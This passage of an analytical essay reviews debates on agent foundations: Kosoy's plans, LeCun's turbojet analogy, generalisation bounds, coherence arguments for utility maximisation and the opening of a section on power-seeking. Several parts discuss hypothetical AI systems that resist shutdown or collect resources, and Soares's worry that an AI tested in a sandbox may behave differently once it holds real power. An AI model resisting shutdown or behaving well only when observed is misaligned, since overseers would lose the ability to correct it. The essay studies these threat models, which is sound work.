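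Deconfusion is therefore the easiest case to defend, but we should not expect it to tell a designer much about what to build. A builder who understands why the off switch might fail has reason to take the problem seriously, but still has to find a design that solves it. Rice and Manheim later added an even more modest case, that the research has some value for safety whether or not it is the most important kind. They recorded an objection to this case too, that research on agents might help companies build more capable AI sooner. The researcher Wei Dai has given this as a reason for stopping work on decision theory.

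Kosoy preferred to classify possible results by the strength of the guarantees they give. The strongest, Plan A, consists of a mathematical definition of alignment, a practical algorithm, and either a proof that the algorithm is aligned or evidence as solid as the evidence in cryptography.

Plan B has the definition and a practical algorithm, but the proof covers a different algorithm that is too slow to use. Informal arguments and experiments then have to support the claim that the practical algorithm is equally aligned. Kosoy's model for this is Q-learning, in which a program learns by trial and error how much reward to expect from each action in each situation. Mathematicians have proved that the program's estimates become correct in the long run under certain conditions, but the method is impractical for large problems. Researchers designed deep Q-learning by analogy with the original,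 using a neural network to make the estimates. It works on much harder problems, but Kosoy knew of no such proof for it.

With Plan C, researchers have only rigorous models of everything that could go wrong and informal arguments that their algorithm avoids it. Kosoy thought that a sane civilisation would not build human-level AI until it could carry out Plan A, but that in the real world people should use the best plan available when competing projects become too dangerous to ignore.

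Plan B is probably the most realistic way for a general theorem to influence a design, but Q-learning also shows its weak point. The theorem inspired the practical algorithm but does not apply to it. This hardly matters in a video game, because the developers can see from the score whether the program has learned to play. A failure of alignment may not show up in any score, so the developers would depend much more on the practical algorithm's resemblance to the one the theorem covers.

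Shah liked all three plans better than MIRI's work because each is about the AI system that people will eventually build. Shah worried about research that might later help somebody carry out one of the plans but did not contribute directly to any of them. Kosoy replied that there were connections. For example, an AI system that has to act on a person's knowledge must translate it from that person's point of view into its own, and MIRI's work on counterfactuals (reasoning about what would happen if things were different) is relevant to that translation.

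### Some agents or all agents

John Wentworth and Kosoy disagreed about the most general case, predicting any agent. In a comment on Rice's post, Wentworth called the problem directly solvable. Kosoy's objection about arbitrary code rests on Rice's theorem (by a different Rice), which implies that no single procedure can determine, for every program, whether it will behave in a given way.

Wentworth later explained to Rice and Manheim what "prediction" meant here. He wanted a theory of agents that would be useful in the same way as statistical mechanics, the part of physics that derives the behaviour of gases and other large systems from the behaviour of their particles. Physicists could in principle calculate everything from quantum mechanics, but in practice they could predict very little of interest without statistical mechanics.

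Kosoy and Wentworth disagree less than their wording suggests. Kosoy was talking about arbitrary code, which includes programs written to defeat analysis. Physicists don't have a useful theory of arbitrary collections of particles either. The ideal gas law assumes that molecules rarely bump into each other, and it fails for a gas under very high pressure. If Wentworth's theory covered only the agents that people are likely to meet, Rice's theorem would not rule it out. Wentworth narrows the subject in this way by looking for selection theorems, which concern the kinds of agents that training or evolution tends to produce, and Kosoy had asked for much the same kind of restriction. But the theory then covers only agents that come from a certain kind of process, rather than "every agent we can understand", and someone has to establish that a given system came from such a process.

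### The rocket and the turbojet

Both sides have argued from comparisons with engineering. Defenders of the research use Eliezer Yudkowsky's comparison with rocketry. As Rice and Manheim recount it, they say that aligning advanced AI without a better understanding of agents would be like trying to reach the Moon without calculus, let alone Newtonian physics. People could build bigger and bigger rockets but still wouldn't know where to point them.

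Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks and was then chief AI scientist at Meta, compared worrying about the alignment of superhuman AI to worrying about the safety of turbojets in 1920 (quoted in *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety*, 2023). LeCun thought there was nothing definite to discuss until there was at least a "semi credible design". TechSpot reported a similar remark to the BBC, with the date given as 1930. In a 2023 interview for TIME's *Yann LeCun*, LeCun added that airliners became safe through decades of fine-tuning, and that explaining how engineers did it would involve very complicated mechanical engineering and thermodynamics.

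Thermodynamics is a general theory, and engineers already had it in 1920. They knew that a heat engine can turn at most a fraction 1 − C/H of the heat it takes in into work, where H is the absolute temperature at which it takes in heat and C is the absolute temperature at which it gives heat off. For an engine working between 1,200 and 300 kelvin, the limit is 75 percent. This limit applied to turbojets before anyone had built one, and knowing it would have saved an inventor from attempting 80 percent. But nobody could have used the theory to find out which blade would crack. LeCun's comparison is therefore a good argument that most safety work has to wait for a design, but it doesn't show that people can know nothing useful beforehand.

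It also matters less to people who expect today's language models to become superintelligent, since they already have a design to examine. LeCun does not expect this, and in the conversation with him and Manyika he still held that a few conceptual breakthroughs were missing. His safety proposal, as described to TIME, is to build fixed objectives into the system so that it can't produce an output that violates them. This is a claim about one kind of architecture, and much of its value depends on whether people write the right objectives.

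The bigger difference between the comparisons concerns failure. Aircraft makers could learn from crashes. LeCun accepts that mistakes with AI may hurt some people, as mistakes with cars and aeroplanes did, but does not think they could wipe out humanity. TIME added an editor's note that trial and error in aviation had killed thousands of passengers. A commenter on *Transcript and Brief Response to Twitter Conversation*, which covers an exchange between LeCun and Yudkowsky, thought the real disagreement was about how much warning there will be, and whether companies like Meta would reliably stop if they couldn't make a system safe.

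Nate Soares of MIRI expects much less room for error. In *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* (2023), he compares testing an advanced AI system to making someone the pretend dictator of a town to find out whether they could be trusted with a country. Good behaviour in the test is weak evidence, because the townspeople can still beat up the pretend dictator, while a real one commands an army. Developers would have to rely on a theory to predict how the system would behave once it had real power, and the theory would have to work the first time it mattered.

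Soares admits that theories often fail such tests. Newtonian mechanics made very accurate predictions for centuries, and the only signs that it was wrong were small anomalies, such as one in the orbit of Mercury. It works for putting a satellite into orbit but would fail for a spacecraft travelling near the speed of light. This is a problem for the rocket comparison, because people in agent foundations hope to find a theory like Newton's. Soares concludes that developers should attempt only the smallest task that would be enough, and would prefer humanity to look for a way to avoid building such systems.

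A commenter on the same essay pointed to the Wright brothers, who began with the published theory of flight, discovered that much of it was wrong, and collected their own data. They solved steering only once they had a glider good enough to practise on. This supports LeCun's view of how engineers learn, but the example applies to AI only if the early failures are survivable.

Shah agreed that if AI developers had to get everything right before a sudden jump in capability, they could learn less from experiments, and the case for working directly on existing systems would be weaker. But Shah was not convinced that MIRI's approach was right. Having fewer chances to experiment would make a precise theory of agents more valuable but no easier to find.

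## What learning theory proves about learners in general

Learning theory is the mathematical study of how programs learn from examples. It is the field where researchers have worked hardest on the kind of error bars that Shah doubted a theory of agents could provide. Many of its theorems apply to a very wide range of learners, but researchers have proved that some kinds of result cannot be both fully general and precise.

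### The no-free-lunch theorem

In 1996 David Wolpert proved that all learning algorithms are equally accurate on inputs outside their training data when accuracy is averaged evenly over every possible task. A case with four inputs is small enough to work out by hand.

Suppose a spam filter's only inputs are whether a message contains a link and whether the sender is in the user's contacts. That makes four kinds of message. Each kind is either junk or not, so there are 2^4 = 16 possible labellings. The filter is trained on the correct labels for three kinds and has to predict the label of the fourth.

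If all three turn out to be junk, only two of the 16 labellings are still possible, and they differ only on the fourth kind. Whichever label a filter guesses for that kind, it is right under one labelling and wrong under the other. The same is true for each of the eight ways the three labels could come out, so every filter is right under eight labellings and wrong under eight, an average accuracy of 50 percent.

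The argument holds for any method of guessing, so a filter that predicts that the fourth kind will resemble the others does no better than one that predicts the opposite.

The weak point is the even average, which treats the fourth label as a fair coin toss whatever the first three were. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021) point out in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* that this amounts to assuming that learning is impossible. Wolpert accepted that some algorithms do better in the real world, but held that anyone who uses one must justify believing that real tasks suit it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that Wolpert must justify the even weights.

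Wolpert's later account, *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), expresses performance as an inner product. We multiply the filter's accuracy under each labelling by that labelling's probability and add up the results. If all 16 labellings are equally probable, the total is one half for every filter. Now suppose the fourth kind matches the majority of the other three in 90 percent of real cases. A filter that follows the majority is then right 90 percent of the time, and one that does the opposite is right 10 percent of the time. This one fact about the tasks is a strong reason to choose the first filter over the second.

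Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, argue that real tasks are alike in having simple data. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces the data. A million zeros have a very short program, but at most about one random string in a million has a program at least 21 bits shorter than the string itself.

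To test real data, the researchers trained networks to predict the labels in image collections and in tables from many fields, then compressed the networks. A compressed network plus a list of corrections often took far less space than the labels alone, which would be almost impossible if the labels were random. The researchers also rearranged tables, including data on airline delays, into images and trained networks designed for images on them. These networks still learned the labels well enough for the researchers to prove guarantees about their accuracy. Even language models with random parameters, before any training, assigned higher probability to simpler sequences of numbers.

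This is good evidence that one learner can do well on many of the tasks people care about. But the evidence is empirical and could not have come from a theorem about all learners.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald give a different reply, which makes no claim about what the world is like. Many standard algorithms take a set of candidate rules as well as data. For any suitable set, learning theorists can prove that the algorithm will probably find a rule nearly as good as the best one in the set. Someone still has to choose a set that contains a good rule, which requires knowing something about the task.

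### Bounds on the gap between training and test error

Guarantees of this kind usually depend on a generalisation bound, which is a limit on how far a learner's error on new examples can exceed its error on the training examples. For a finite set of candidate rules, a simple bound is

gap ≤ √((ln k + ln(1/δ)) / 2n),

where k is the number of candidates, n is the number of training examples and δ is the chance that the bound fails. With 1,000 candidates, 10,000 examples and a 5 percent chance of failure, the gap is at most 2.2 percentage points. The formula has no term for the architecture or the subject matter. It does require the training examples to be independent and to come from the same source as the new ones, so it doesn't cover the UK AISI's worry about models that act unsafely in a different setting.

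Many useful sets of rules are infinite, so theorists measure their capacity, roughly how flexibly the rules can fit arbitrary labels. One measure, the VC dimension, is the largest number of inputs that the rules can label in every possible way. It is four for our spam filter if all 16 labellings are candidates. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) explains that a set of rules has a guarantee that works for every source of data if and only if its capacity is finite, and that the guarantee is stronger when the capacity is smaller.

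Large neural networks have so much capacity that such guarantees become useless. For a network with a million 32-bit parameters trained on 50,000 images, the number of candidates is 2^32,000,000, and the formula gives a maximum gap of about 1,500 percentage points. Researchers call a bound vacuous when it is no better than what guessing would achieve.

Training might reach only a small, simple part of this huge set, in which case the real capacity would be much lower. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) tested this by replacing the correct labels of training images with random ones. Networks that could reach only simple rules should have struggled, but these memorised the random labels almost perfectly, with the same training settings as for the correct labels. The table gives results on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs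 in ten categories, for networks trained without the usual techniques for discouraging memorisation.

| Network | Parameters | Test accuracy after training on true labels | Training accuracy on random labels | Test accuracy after training on random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Plain network with three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |

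On ImageNet, a larger collection with 1,000 categories, a network reached 95.20 percent training accuracy on about a million random labels.

The gap between Inception's training and test accuracy was about 14 percentage points with true labels and 90 with random ones, although the architecture, training method and number of images were the same. A bound on the gap that depends only on those three things must be at least 90 points, so it can't explain why the gap was only 14 with true labels. Such a bound doesn't help a designer choose an architecture either, because all three networks tested can memorise random labels, yet their test accuracy with true labels differs by up to 33 points.

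### An informative bound from the trained network

Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, got a useful generalization bound by adding facts about the trained network. They trained six networks on 55,000 images of handwritten digits to tell 0–4 from 5–9. The networks had between 326,000 and 2.4 million parameters, and the best known upper limits on their VC dimensions ran from 26 million to 187 million, so bounds based on this measure of capacity were too loose to be useful.

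Dziugaite and Roy used a PAC-Bayes bound, which applies to a learner that picks its rule at random from a probability distribution. The bound is small if the distribution has low training error and is close to another distribution fixed before training. They started from each network's trained parameters, added random noise, and searched for the amount and pattern of noise that minimized the bound. A network that still works with imprecise parameters takes less information to describe, which lowers the bound.

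The resulting bounds on test error were between 16.1 and 22.3 percent, while the measured error of the noisy networks was about 3 percent. For one network, the penalty for distance from the starting distribution was 5,144. When Dziugaite and Roy trained a network of the same shape on random labels, the penalty was 201,131 and the bound was 135 percent. Their method could therefore distinguish a network trained on true labels from one trained on random labels, which the older bounds could not do.

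A developer who only wants the error rate would do better to test the network on 10,000 new images. The bound mainly helps explain good performance by connecting it to a measurable property of the trained network.

### Why no bound is tight in every case

Researchers have proposed many other measures that might predict how well a network generalises. *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues, 2019) tested more than 40 of them on over 10,000 image networks and found that some did well and others failed surprisingly. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) tested 24 measures more strictly. Each measure had at least one setting in which it always predicted the wrong direction of change in generalisation.

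In *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found*, Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023) proved that part of this failure is unavoidable. They call a bound uniformly tight if it is close to the true error for every combination of learning algorithm and data. Their first main result concerns bounds calculated from only the training set, the learned rule and the set of candidate rules.

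Suppose a network can label 1,000 images in any way, and it trains on 500 of them until it labels those without mistakes. It may have learned the true rule, in which case its error on all 1,000 is zero. Or its predictions for the other 500 may be unrelated to their true labels, in which case it gets about half of those wrong and its overall error is about 25 percent. The training set and the learned rule can be identical in both cases, so any estimate based only on them must be the same in both. The estimate with the smallest worst-case error is 12.5 percent, which is off by about 12.5 points in either case.

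Gastpar and colleagues proved a general version of this for any set of rules with a large VC dimension d and at most d/2 training examples. In that setting, every such estimate is off by about an eighth or more in at least 49 percent of the combinations they count. The count gives equal weight to every labelling, as Wolpert's does, so it can't show how often a bound will be loose on real photographs. But it does mean that no formula of this kind can be precise everywhere.

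Information about the algorithm helps to estimate its performance, but only up to a point. If an algorithm does well on some tasks in a sufficiently rich set, it does badly on others that produce similar training data, so an estimate that is right for the first group will be wrong for the second. Bounds can be tight if they also assume something about the data. The researchers recommend that anyone who proposes a bound for very large networks should state which data or algorithms it is meant for.

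This theorem formalizes the tradeoff between scope and precision. It concerns only how tight a bound is, and a loose bound is still a correct upper limit on the error. Gastpar and colleagues also acknowledge that people may reasonably not care about uniform tightness, because they can check whether a bound is tight for the network they have.

### Wilson's defence of the general frameworks

Wilson (2025) argues in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* that learning theorists never needed to rethink generalisation. Wilson says Zhang and colleagues' results are a problem for VC dimension and similar measures, but that PAC-Bayes and an even simpler bound explain them. The simpler bound replaces ln k in the formula above with ln(1/P), where P is the weight we give a rule before seeing the data. If we give more weight to rules with short descriptions, the penalty depends on how far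 we can compress the trained network, however many other rules it could have learned.

For example, if the million-parameter network compresses to 8,000 bits, the maximum gap falls from 1,500 percentage points to about 24. Wilson cites a bound of this type that limits the CIFAR-10 error of a network with millions of parameters to 16.6 percent, with at least 95 percent confidence.

Wilson also shows that this behaviour is not unique to neural networks. A polynomial with powers of x up to 150 can fit pure noise exactly, but if training penalises the higher powers more heavily, the polynomial fits simple data with a simple curve. Wilson calls this a soft inductive bias because the learner prefers some rules without excluding the rest. The same bound works for polynomials and neural networks, so it doesn't depend on the architecture, and people can apply it to a particular system by measuring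 that system.

Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn object to this explanation because such bounds are tight only if the rules that fit the data are compressible, which is an assumption about the learning problem. Simplicity also depends on the description language, since a rule that is short in one language may be long in another. The preference for simple rules is a substantial claim about which rules will work, although calling it "Occam's razor" makes it look like a general principle of method.

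Both sides are partly right. Someone who already has a trained network can measure its compressed size without assuming anything about it. But Wilson's bound can't explain why training on real data produces compressible networks. For that, Wilson relies on evidence from Goldblum and colleagues that real data are simple. Wilson also lists several things that remain poorly understood, including why larger networks seem to compress better.

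### Bounds for large language models

Researchers have since extended these methods to language models. Earlier bounds were vacuous for models with billions of parameters and applied only to versions compressed so heavily that they wrote poor text. In *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, Lotfi, Kuang and Amos (2024) treated each token (a word or piece of a word), rather than each document, as a data point. This gave them far more data points and led to informative bounds for models as large as LLaMA2-70B, which has 70 billion parameters.

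*Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) bounds the gap between a model's loss on its training data and its expected loss on new data. The bound depends on measurable properties of the particular model, including the number of parameters per training token, how much the loss varies between tokens, and how much worse the model performs when its parameters are stored less precisely. In the paper's typical case, with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, 20 training tokens per parameter and 3 bits per parameter, the gap is at most about 1.8 nats per token (a nat is about 1.44 bits).

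The training loss in this example is about 2 nats, so the loss on new tokens is guaranteed to be at most about 3.8. Guessing would give about 11. A loss of 2 nats means the model typically gives the correct next token about a 14 percent chance. The guarantee corresponds to about 2 percent, and guessing to 0.002 percent. When Finzi and colleagues tested the bound on the Pythia family of models, it improved as the models grew, although they had to leave out the largest one because it did not compress properly.

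Other researchers are looking for better quantities to measure. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) replaces the number of parameters with the number of features that a model uses internally. The resulting bound for Gemma-2B is 13.60 bits per token, compared with 17.97 for random guessing. The bound for the older GPT-2 Small is only just informative, at 14.84 compared with 15.62. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) examines the search for a good prompt with few examples, and finds that bounds can be tighter if they start from assumptions that fit the data. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) addresses training in which a model is rewarded for answers that can be checked.

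These improve on the theories of deep learning that Shah had in mind, but they are still a long way from guaranteeing safe behaviour. The bound from Finzi and colleagues covers only the next token after a context from the training data. They note that it doesn't directly cover whole new sequences or the quality of the text a model generates.

### Which kind of generality the theorems concern

The results differ in what they hold fixed and what they allow to vary.

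| Result | Architectures | Training methods | Tasks and data |
|---|---|---|---|
| No-free-lunch theorem (Wolpert) | Any | Any fixed rule for learning from data | An even average over all labellings |
| Capacity bounds | Any with finite capacity | Any | Any single source of independent examples |
| No uniformly tight bound (Gastpar and colleagues) | Any with enough capacity for the amount of data | Many that fit the training data perfectly | All labellings that the rules can produce |
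| Bound from noisy parameters (Dziugaite and Roy) | Tested on plain neural networks | Any, but the number depends on the parameters it finds | Any single source, but informative only for the true labels |
| Bound from compression (Finzi and colleagues) | Language models | Any, but the number depends on the trained model | Any text, but informative only if the model predicts it well and compresses well |

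Wolpert showed that a spam filter's accuracy on emails outside its training set averages 50 percent over all possible labellings. That average stays the same if we assume the filter is a transformer with 48 layers, but it can change if we assume some labellings are more likely than others. Learning theory therefore directly supports critics who want premises about data, but it supports only by analogy the claim that designers need premises about architecture.

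Architecture matters in practice, as the 33-point difference between Inception and the plain network shows. Inception searches every part of an image for the same small patterns, which works well because a cat looks much the same on the left of a photograph as on the right. The design would have no such advantage on data where position changed the meaning of every pattern. So a designer needs to know something about photographs, as well as about the network, to know that Inception is a good choice.

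## Utility maximisation, a description that fits any behaviour

The best-known general claim about agents is that any sufficiently capable agent will act as if it is maximising expected utility. Bounds on a learner's error become informative when combined with facts about the data or the trained network. The claim about agents also needs added facts, but people have often used it without them.

Expected utility is the average of the utilities of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. If someone assigns a utility of 3 to tea, 2 to coffee and 1 to water, a coin toss between tea and water has an expected utility of ½ × 3 + ½ × 1 = 2, so they should like it as much as coffee. The sizes of the numbers now matter as well as their order. If tea were worth 10, the toss would be worth 5.5 and they should choose it over coffee.

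### Coherence arguments

The usual support for the claim comes from coherence arguments, which hold that an agent whose choices break certain rules can be led into a sure loss. In an example from Yudkowsky, someone prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples, each strongly enough to pay a penny for the swap. They start with an apple and pay a penny to exchange it for a cherry, another to exchange the cherry for a banana, and a third to exchange the banana for an apple. They have an apple again, but three fewer pennies. This is called a money pump, and someone who ranks the three fruits in a consistent order is safe from it.

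In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved the most famous theorem about such rules. It concerns choices between lotteries, such as a 50 percent chance of one outcome and a 50 percent chance of another. Two of its four rules are completeness (for any two options, the agent prefers one or is exactly indifferent) and transitivity (an agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C). The other two concern probabilities. If an agent's preferences obey all four, there is a utility function whose expected value is higher for one lottery than for another exactly when the agent prefers the first.

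Shah regards this as a compact way to describe choices. With ten outcomes there are 45 pairs to compare and infinitely many lotteries, but ten numbers are enough to work out every choice. The theorem doesn't restrict what the ten numbers are or what counts as an outcome.

Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, sets out how people use coherence arguments to support a warning about AI. An agent that doesn't maximise expected utility does worse by its own standards in at least some situations. Advanced AI will tend to avoid this, so it will roughly maximise expected utility. That is much the same as pursuing a goal, and a very capable system that pursues a goal different from ours is dangerous. In 2018 Shah disputed the step from maximising utility to pursuing a goal.

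### A robot that only twitches

Shah's argument uses a construction others had noticed before. For any agent, we can define a utility function that assigns 1 to every history in which the agent does exactly what it in fact does, and 0 to every other history. A history is everything that happens from start to finish, including the agent's own actions. The agent is certain to get a utility of 1, while an agent with a probability p of acting differently at some point has an expected utility of only 1 − p. So the original agent maximises expected utility, whatever it does.

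Suppose a robot in a corridor twitches twice, and each twitch moves it one metre left or right. If it twitches left and then right, we can assign a utility of 1 to that history and 0 to the three other possible histories. The robot is then a utility maximiser. A robot that twitches right twice is also one, with a different utility function.

Shah's example is a robot whose motors are connected to a random number generator. If it breaks down halfway through, we can assign a utility of 1 to the history in which it breaks at that moment. This robot will not try to prevent the breakdown. But a very intelligent robot that wanted to twitch as much as possible would have a reason to collect spare parts and stop people from switching it off. Both robots maximise expected utility, so we can't use that description to work out which of them to worry about.

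Nobody would build an advanced AI system that only twitches. Shah agrees, but points out that this is a fact about the people who build AI systems, and we can't derive it from the theorem.

### What happens when we restrict the utility function

The claim regains some content if we limit what the utility function can depend on. *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* does this by placing value only on the state of the world at a final time. Its agent can choose different actions in different states, and each action has only one possible result.

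We can see the effect by letting the robot in the corridor start at either mark 0 or mark 2. It has four possible sequences of twitches from each starting mark, so there are 4 × 4 = 16 possible robots. Now suppose that only the robot's final position matters, and that no two positions are equally good.

A robot that always twitches left and then right ends where it began. Starting at mark 0, it could have reached mark 2 but ended at 0, so 0 must be better than 2. Starting at mark 2, it could have reached mark 0 but ended at 2, so 2 must also be better than 0. No utility function of the permitted kind fits both choices. The same reasoning rules out every robot that ends where it began from both starts, and the one that goes from 0 to 2 and from 2 to 0. This excludes five robots in total and leaves 11.

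| What we assume about the utility function | Robots left | Content |
|---|---|---|
| It can depend on the whole history | 16 | 0 bits |
| It depends only on final position, and ties are allowed | 16 | 0 bits |
| It depends only on final position, with no ties | 11 | 0.54 bits |
| As above, but the final state includes a record of the start and every twitch | 16 | 0 bits |
| It depends only on final position, and mark 2 is best | 2 | 3 bits |

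If ties are allowed, we can give every position the same value, and then all 16 robots do equally well. The claim also loses its content if the state includes a record of the start and the twitches, because no final state can then be reached from both starts, and the robot never faces the same choice twice. Real actions leave such traces in computer memory, scratched floors and what people remember. Shah therefore doubted that a utility function over states of the world would rescue the argument unless the states were very coarse, covering only features that people care about.

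Yudkowsky's examples restrict what counts as an outcome. In one, Yudkowsky explicitly assumes that a hospital administrator cares only about how many lives are saved. This is reasonable for an administrator, but von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem holds whether the outcomes are final positions or entire histories. Someone who applies the theorem to an AI system has to add the restriction and justify it.

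One reply to Shah proposed instead that we call a system goal-directed only if treating it as a utility maximiser is the best way to predict it. A short program that prints "twitch" over and over is a better way to predict the twitching robot than a long one that models the world and works out which twitches maximise a peculiar utility function. A chess program, however, is easier to predict if we assume it is trying to win. Shah thought this test depended too much on what the observer knows. Some of Shah's relatives understand their laptops best by imagining that the laptops want something, but that is no reason to fear that the laptops will take over the world. Measuring the length of the shortest accurate program avoids this problem, although somebody would still have to find that program for a real system.

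### Does coherence push agents towards goals?

Grace accepts that any behaviour fits some utility function but denies that this makes coherence arguments irrelevant. Shah's argument is about what follows logically, but forecasts about AI need probabilities, and coherence could make some behaviours much more likely without ruling any out.

Grace also argues that an agent can look coherent to an observer without being coherent inside. Suppose two couples are sitting in parked cars. One couple is happy there, while the other can't agree whether to drive to the mountains or the sea. Neither car is moving, but the second probably will once the couple agrees.

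Grace's other example is an assistant program that buys its owner a gym membership for $5 a week. It accepts a $7 upgrade that adds morning classes, then a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The owner now pays $6 for a membership that is no better than the first. We can invent a utility function that these purchases maximise. But if the program contains something like a desire for a good membership and a desire to save money, it is wasting a dollar a week by its own standards. The program might correct itself, its makers might correct it, or a less wasteful competitor might replace it.

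Grace guesses that such corrections usually leave an agent with more consistent versions of the preferences it already had. An agent that is inconsistent about whether a red ball is worth ten or fifteen blue ones will probably settle on about twelve. It is unlikely to end up wanting a particular sequence of twitches. As it wastes less, it will become more effective at getting what it wants.

This plausibly explains the direction of the pressure, but Grace does not know how strong it is. Humans still make inconsistent choices between gambles after hundreds of thousands of years. The pressure also requires an agent that has preferences, and somebody or something that notices the conflict between them and can remove it. Whether these conditions hold depends on the particular system and the people around it.

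Shah replied that the two of them mostly agreed, and that an agent that already has weak or conflicting goals may well come to pursue them more consistently. Shah disputed the earlier step, from "this system is intelligent" to "this system has goals at all", and questioned whether GPT-3, then a leading language model, cared about anything. Grace then wrote a summary, AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?*, which Shah approved. It accepts that coherence does not logically require goal-directed behaviour.

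Ngo thought both of them had missed something more basic, and wrote in a comment on Grace's essay that nobody had explained what it means for a real agent to be a utility maximiser. Shah's construction applies if we define the agent's preferences by its behaviour. To define them by its internals instead, we need an account of which internal parts count as preferences, and Grace did not have one.

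Ngo compared utility to the health points in a video game, where a character dies when its points reach zero. We could prove theorems about health points in a certain class of games, such as that having more is always better. Real people also die if they take too much damage, but that doesn't make health points a good account of human health. Daniel Kokotajlo, another AI researcher, answered that a points system that worked for real patients would greatly help doctors decide whom to treat first. Ngo agreed, but said that someone designing an artificial liver needs to know about cells and tissues, and would learn nothing from the aim of maximising its health points. An AI designer is in the liver designer's position, because a utility function may summarise what a finished system tends to choose but doesn't describe the parts that produce those choices.

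### Yudkowsky's argument from training

Yudkowsky has since commented under Shah's essay that the objection doesn't address how the argument works in practice. Developers train AI systems by grading later outcomes, and a system that goes in circles gets worse grades. Training would therefore remove any strong preference for histories full of circular trades, just as evolution has left most animals with fairly consistent desires in daily life.

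This is a much better argument than the theorem alone, because it includes a premise about training. Another commenter divided it into two claims. The first is that the agent cares about outcomes, and the second is that a highly competent agent that cares about outcomes will behave in certain dangerous ways. Shah argues that the first claim needs its own support. The commenter thought that current training provides some, since companies already reward models for reaching checkable results, but said there was no airtight proof.

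The same discussion gave an example of how the first part can fail. A class of teenagers trades in a pretend stock market, but they don't care about making pretend money and only want the share prices to show funny numbers such as 666. The market will be full of easy profits that nobody takes. Someone replied that these teenagers would soon run out of money, leaving the trading to those who did care about it. That is true if such traders exist and players who run out of money must leave the game. An AI system faces the same pressure only if its training or its competitors penalise waste in a similar way.

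### Thornley's objection to the theorems

Shah argues that the conclusion of the coherence arguments is empty. The philosopher Elliott Thornley has a separate objection, that the conclusion doesn't follow from the theorems cited for it. People often write as if these theorems show that any agent that can't be represented as maximising expected utility is liable to pursue a dominated strategy, one that is worse than some other available strategy. Thornley went through the theorems, including von Neumann and Morgenstern's, and found that none of them establishes this.

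The weak point is completeness. Suppose an agent prefers a week in Rome with free breakfast to the same week without breakfast, but has no preference between a week in Oslo and either Rome trip. This differs from indifference, because an agent that valued Oslo exactly as much as Rome without breakfast would have to prefer Rome with breakfast to Oslo. An agent with such gaps in its preferences might exchange Rome with breakfast for Oslo, and then Oslo for Rome without breakfast. Neither swap goes against its preferences, but it ends up with a trip it likes less than the one it started with.

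Thornley answers that the agent can avoid the loss, without filling the gaps in its preferences, by never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. Once it has given up Rome with breakfast, it refuses Rome without breakfast and keeps Oslo.

A critic who had defended the standard argument in a book objected that the agent has no reason to follow this policy. The critic argued that once Rome with breakfast is no longer available, nothing on offer is better than Rome without it, so the earlier option shouldn't matter. Thornley replied that the question is what advanced artificial agents will do, and that they might avoid dominated strategies in this way. This reply seems right for a forecast, since a developer could train an agent to follow the policy whether or not a philosopher would call it rational. Other critics found completeness a reasonable assumption and asked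 for a realistic example of a powerful and useful system without it. One answer was that filling every gap in an agent's preferences can take a great deal of thought, and filling them carelessly can create the circular preferences that make an agent exploitable.

Thornley's agent is also an exception only if we restrict the utility function. Its choice between Oslo and Rome without breakfast depends on what it turned down earlier, so no utility function over holidays alone fits everything it may do. A utility function over whole histories would easily fit its behaviour, just as one fits the twitching robot's.

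### What is left for a designer

The claim about utility depends on its premises. If an agent has complete preferences, cares only about coarse outcomes and isn't indifferent between them, it must choose consistently between the same outcomes in different situations or it will sometimes do worse by its own standards. This rules out some designs, as it ruled out five of the 16 robots. A developer could also use it as a test, because an agent that pays to go round in circles does not meet all the conditions.

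In the corridor, however, learning that the robot ranked positions consistently gave about half a bit of information, while learning that it ranked mark 2 first gave three bits. Bales similarly concludes in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation* that a formal model of how an AI system makes decisions can matter less than which goals, if any, it is likely to develop.

A designer might also be able to choose which of the premises an agent satisfies. Thornley calls this approach constructive decision theory, meaning the use of ideas from decision theory to design and train artificial agents. For example, dropping completeness might allow an agent to have no preference about when people shut it down, although some theorems make this harder than it sounds.

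A designer could also try to build an agent that cares about how it acts as well as about the final outcome. An agent that refuses to lie, even when a lie would lead to a better outcome, has a preference about histories. Assuming that a capable agent must care only about final outcomes excludes this design without an argument. One argument against relying on the design is that an AI system that objects to doing something itself may not object to building a successor that does it. To judge whether the preference would survive, a designer would have to investigate how developers trained the system and whether it can build successors.

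## Power-seeking theorems and the premises about training they lack

Anything an agent does fits some utility function over whole histories, so researchers sought a stronger result by considering only utility functions over states of the world. They proved that, in many simple models, most of these functions make it worthwhile for an agent to stay switched on and keep its options open.

In 2012, before anyone had proved the power-seeking theorems, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that certain means, such as staying alive and acquiring resources, help with a very wide range of goals, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. This is the instrumental convergence thesis. For example, a robot can't fetch coffee or make paperclips after someone has switched it off. The thesis covers agents with widely different goals and architectures, and many people who think advanced AI could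 be catastrophic rely on it.

### A robot at a junction

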